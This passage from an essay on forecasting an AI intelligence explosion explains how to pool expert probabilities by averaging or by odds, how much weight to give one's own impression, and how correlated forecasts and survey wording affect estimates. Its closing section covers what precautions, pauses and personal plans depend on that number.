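As *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes, predictions also become more correlated when people can see what others have predicted, and the group can become less accurate. Clarke recommends that people who give a date say whom they are deferring to, and ask others who give one to do the same. For example, a person might say that they use Cotra's date because she seems to have thought about it most, or that they put their own numbers into her model after thinking for half an hour.

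### Pooling the numbers

The ordinary average of 20 and 50 per cent is 35. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 0.25 and a 50 per cent chance is odds of 1, so the pooled odds are

√(0.25 × 1) = 0.5

and the probability is 0.5/1.5, or 33 per cent.

Now the reader adds the independent impression of 5 per cent, which is odds of 1/19. If it gets a quarter of the weight and the experts share the rest equally, the pooled odds are

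0.25^0.375 × 1^0.375 × (1/19)^0.25 = 0.285

or a probability of about 22 per cent. The table shows what happens with other weights.

| Weight on the reader's own 5% | Pooled by odds | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 35% |
| One tenth | 29% | 32% |
| One quarter | 22% | 27.5% |
| One half | 14% | 20% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

The two methods differ most when someone gives a very small probability. If the reader's impression has a quarter of the weight, lowering it from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the ordinary average only from 27.5 to 26 per cent, but would reduce the pooled-odds answer from 22 to 10 per cent. With pooled odds, an impression of exactly zero would make the answer zero, whatever the experts thought. Pooling by odds is therefore risky for anyone who writes "0.1 per cent" when they mean "very unlikely".

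The ordinary average makes sense if one of the forecasters is right and the reader can't tell which. The reader can also combine whole distributions by averaging the probabilities for each year, and the result stays wide when the forecasters disagree. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord suggests that such a mixture of Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's forecasts from 2023 would be a reasonable choice.

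Another of Clarke's commenters proposes a more aggressive rule, that someone with no evidence of their own should multiply their prior odds by each expert's odds. Two experts who each say 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, would move a listener from 50 per cent to 94 per cent, or odds of 16 to 1. As in Goldman's calculation, this is right only if the experts found separate evidence. Erdil and Kokotajlo know most of the same facts, so averaging their estimates works better.

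The results in the table depend most on how much weight readers give their own impression, and no formula can determine that weight. Huemer would set it close to zero. A machine-learning researcher who has thought about the feedback loop for years could defend a weight of one half. For someone who has spent a few weeks reading, a tenth seems easier to justify than a quarter, and it gives a combined estimate of 29 per cent.

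The result also depends on how the reader treats the experts. Before the reader adds their own view, the combined estimate is 33 per cent. Giving Erdil twice Kokotajlo's weight lowers it to 28, and giving Kokotajlo twice Erdil's weight raises it to 39. With equal weights, putting Erdil's probability at 10 per cent instead of 20 lowers it to 25. All these choices are defensible, so the example supports an answer of roughly 15 to 40 per cent, and a reader who reports "22 per cent" should explain how they got it.

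### Deciding in advance what would change the result

Suppose the reader settles on 22 per cent. A useful observation would be an independent evaluator reporting, by the end of 2027, that a leading company is making AI progress at five times its earlier pace. The reader thinks this has a 30 per cent chance of happening and would raise their estimate to 50 per cent. That fixes what they must do if it doesn't happen, because the two possible estimates have to average out to the present one:

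0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22

So the reader has to be willing to lower their estimate to 10 per cent if 2027 ends without such a report. Anyone who would rise to 50 per cent on seeing evidence for the theory but stay at 22 per cent without it should already be above 22 per cent.

Tadepalli thinks many people broke this rule in November 2026, and calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He points to evidence on the other side that got less attention. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the newest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, this means the newest AI makes a researcher about 1.3 times as fast, while Anthropic's staff had reported a factor of 12 in their emoji polls. He suspects that asking for a multiple encourages large answers,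 since few people would describe themselves as 1,100 per cent more productive, which is equivalent to a factor of 12.

The two surveys covered different companies and compared AI with different things, so they don't contradict each other outright. But a reader who raised their estimate because of METR's report should lower it a little because of OpenAI's survey.

### Quicker and slower alternatives

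Adopting one trusted forecaster's view takes five minutes. It suits someone who knows the forecaster's record and will notice when the forecast changes, which can happen quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Twelve weeks later, they and their colleagues made the large revision that followed METR's report. Someone who adopted the August forecast and didn't check for updates would now hold a view that the forecasters have abandoned.

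A survey median is useful to a journalist or civil servant who has to report what a profession thinks. It is a poor answer to the question about 2029, because the large surveys didn't include that question, and the dates respondents gave varied by decades depending on how the questions were worded.

A prediction platform is a good choice for someone who wants to check a number a few times a year without following the debate. On Metaculus, the community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent predictions, so a few careless forecasters hardly affect it. But a platform can be wrong for years and mislead anyone who bases long-term plans on its forecast. Ord reproduces a graph in which the Metaculus forecast of the time until artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period.

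AI forecasting systems now match the best human forecasters on short-range questions, though they have done worse on conditional ones. They suit someone who has very little time but can write a precise question and judge the reasons the system gives. Asking several systems may add little, because their errors can be highly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. With errors that correlated, three models are about as informative as 1.2 independent models.

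Some of that correlation would arise without any shared bias, because every error depends on the same outcome. Two forecasters who independently answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also used the models without web search, so today's systems may be more varied. It would still be unwise to count three matching answers from AI systems as three independent opinions.

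The slowest alternative is to defer on the components and reason only about how they fit together. The reader asks AI company staff how soon AI will automate research, asks economists whether the returns are high enough, and does the multiplication. This makes the best use of what each group knows, but it can give strange results. Suppose an engineer and an economist answer as follows:

| | AI automates AI research in time | If so, progress runs away | Both |
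|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Economist | 20% | 90% | 18% |

Both experts give an explosion an 18 per cent chance. A reader who trusts each expert on their own subject multiplies 90 per cent by 90 per cent and gets 81 per cent. A reader who averages the two experts' estimates for each component multiplies 55 per cent by 55 per cent and gets about 30 per cent. The 81 per cent figure could be right if each expert is too pessimistic about the subject they know less well. It could also be badly wrong, for example if the economist is picturing more complete automation than the engineer is, which would take longer but leave fewer bottlenecks.

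Someone who defers to experts on individual steps of the argument therefore has to check that the experts mean the same thing by each step. This takes several evenings and some knowledge of at least one of the fields. The effort is worthwhile for a policy analyst or a grant-maker, who will need to know which part of the estimate to revise when there is news. Most other people will do about as well by averaging the forecasts of two or three forecasters who disagree.

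### What turns on the number

Ord doubts that people should pick a side between short and long timelines. Experts have disagreed for years, so anyone who gives a narrow range of dates is allowing very little chance that an equally good judge who disagrees is closer to the truth. Many experts have wide ranges themselves. Ord's forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. His 80 per cent interval runs from three years to a hundred, with a median of 2038. He wrote before the revisions of November 2026, which are a reason to move some probability to earlier years but not to drop the later ones.

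A wide range of possible dates does not justify choosing a favourite one. Ord compares doing so to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as normal because the experts also consider it credible that it won't. Planning only for the most likely period is also a mistake. Ord used a forecast by Kokotajlo that gave a 28 per cent chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent for the next term and 37 per cent for later ones. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have had about a two in three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

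Many decisions are the same whether the chance of an intelligence explosion is 20 per cent or 50 per cent. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 if an explosion happened. It is worth taking whenever the chance is above 1/20, or 5 per cent, so Erdil and Kokotajlo should both want it. Making AI companies disclose how much AI is speeding up their research is probably a precaution of this kind. If the cost were 8 units, the chance would have to be above 40 per cent, and the two would disagree about whether to take the precaution.

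A pause in AI development has much greater downsides. Lifland and colleagues say it is incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Besides the probability, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how well future AIs are likely to treat people. A reader could therefore agree with one of them about the probability and with the other about the pause.

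For personal plans, Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book would keep about 80 per cent of its value. If the chance were 50 per cent, it would keep half. The alternative might be a quick project that keeps its full value. A book that would otherwise be three times as valuable as that project is the better choice at either probability, but one that would be only one and a half times as valuable is better at 20 per cent and worse at 50. Ord adds that work on AI safety may be more valuable now, while few people are doing it, which favours the quick project in close cases.
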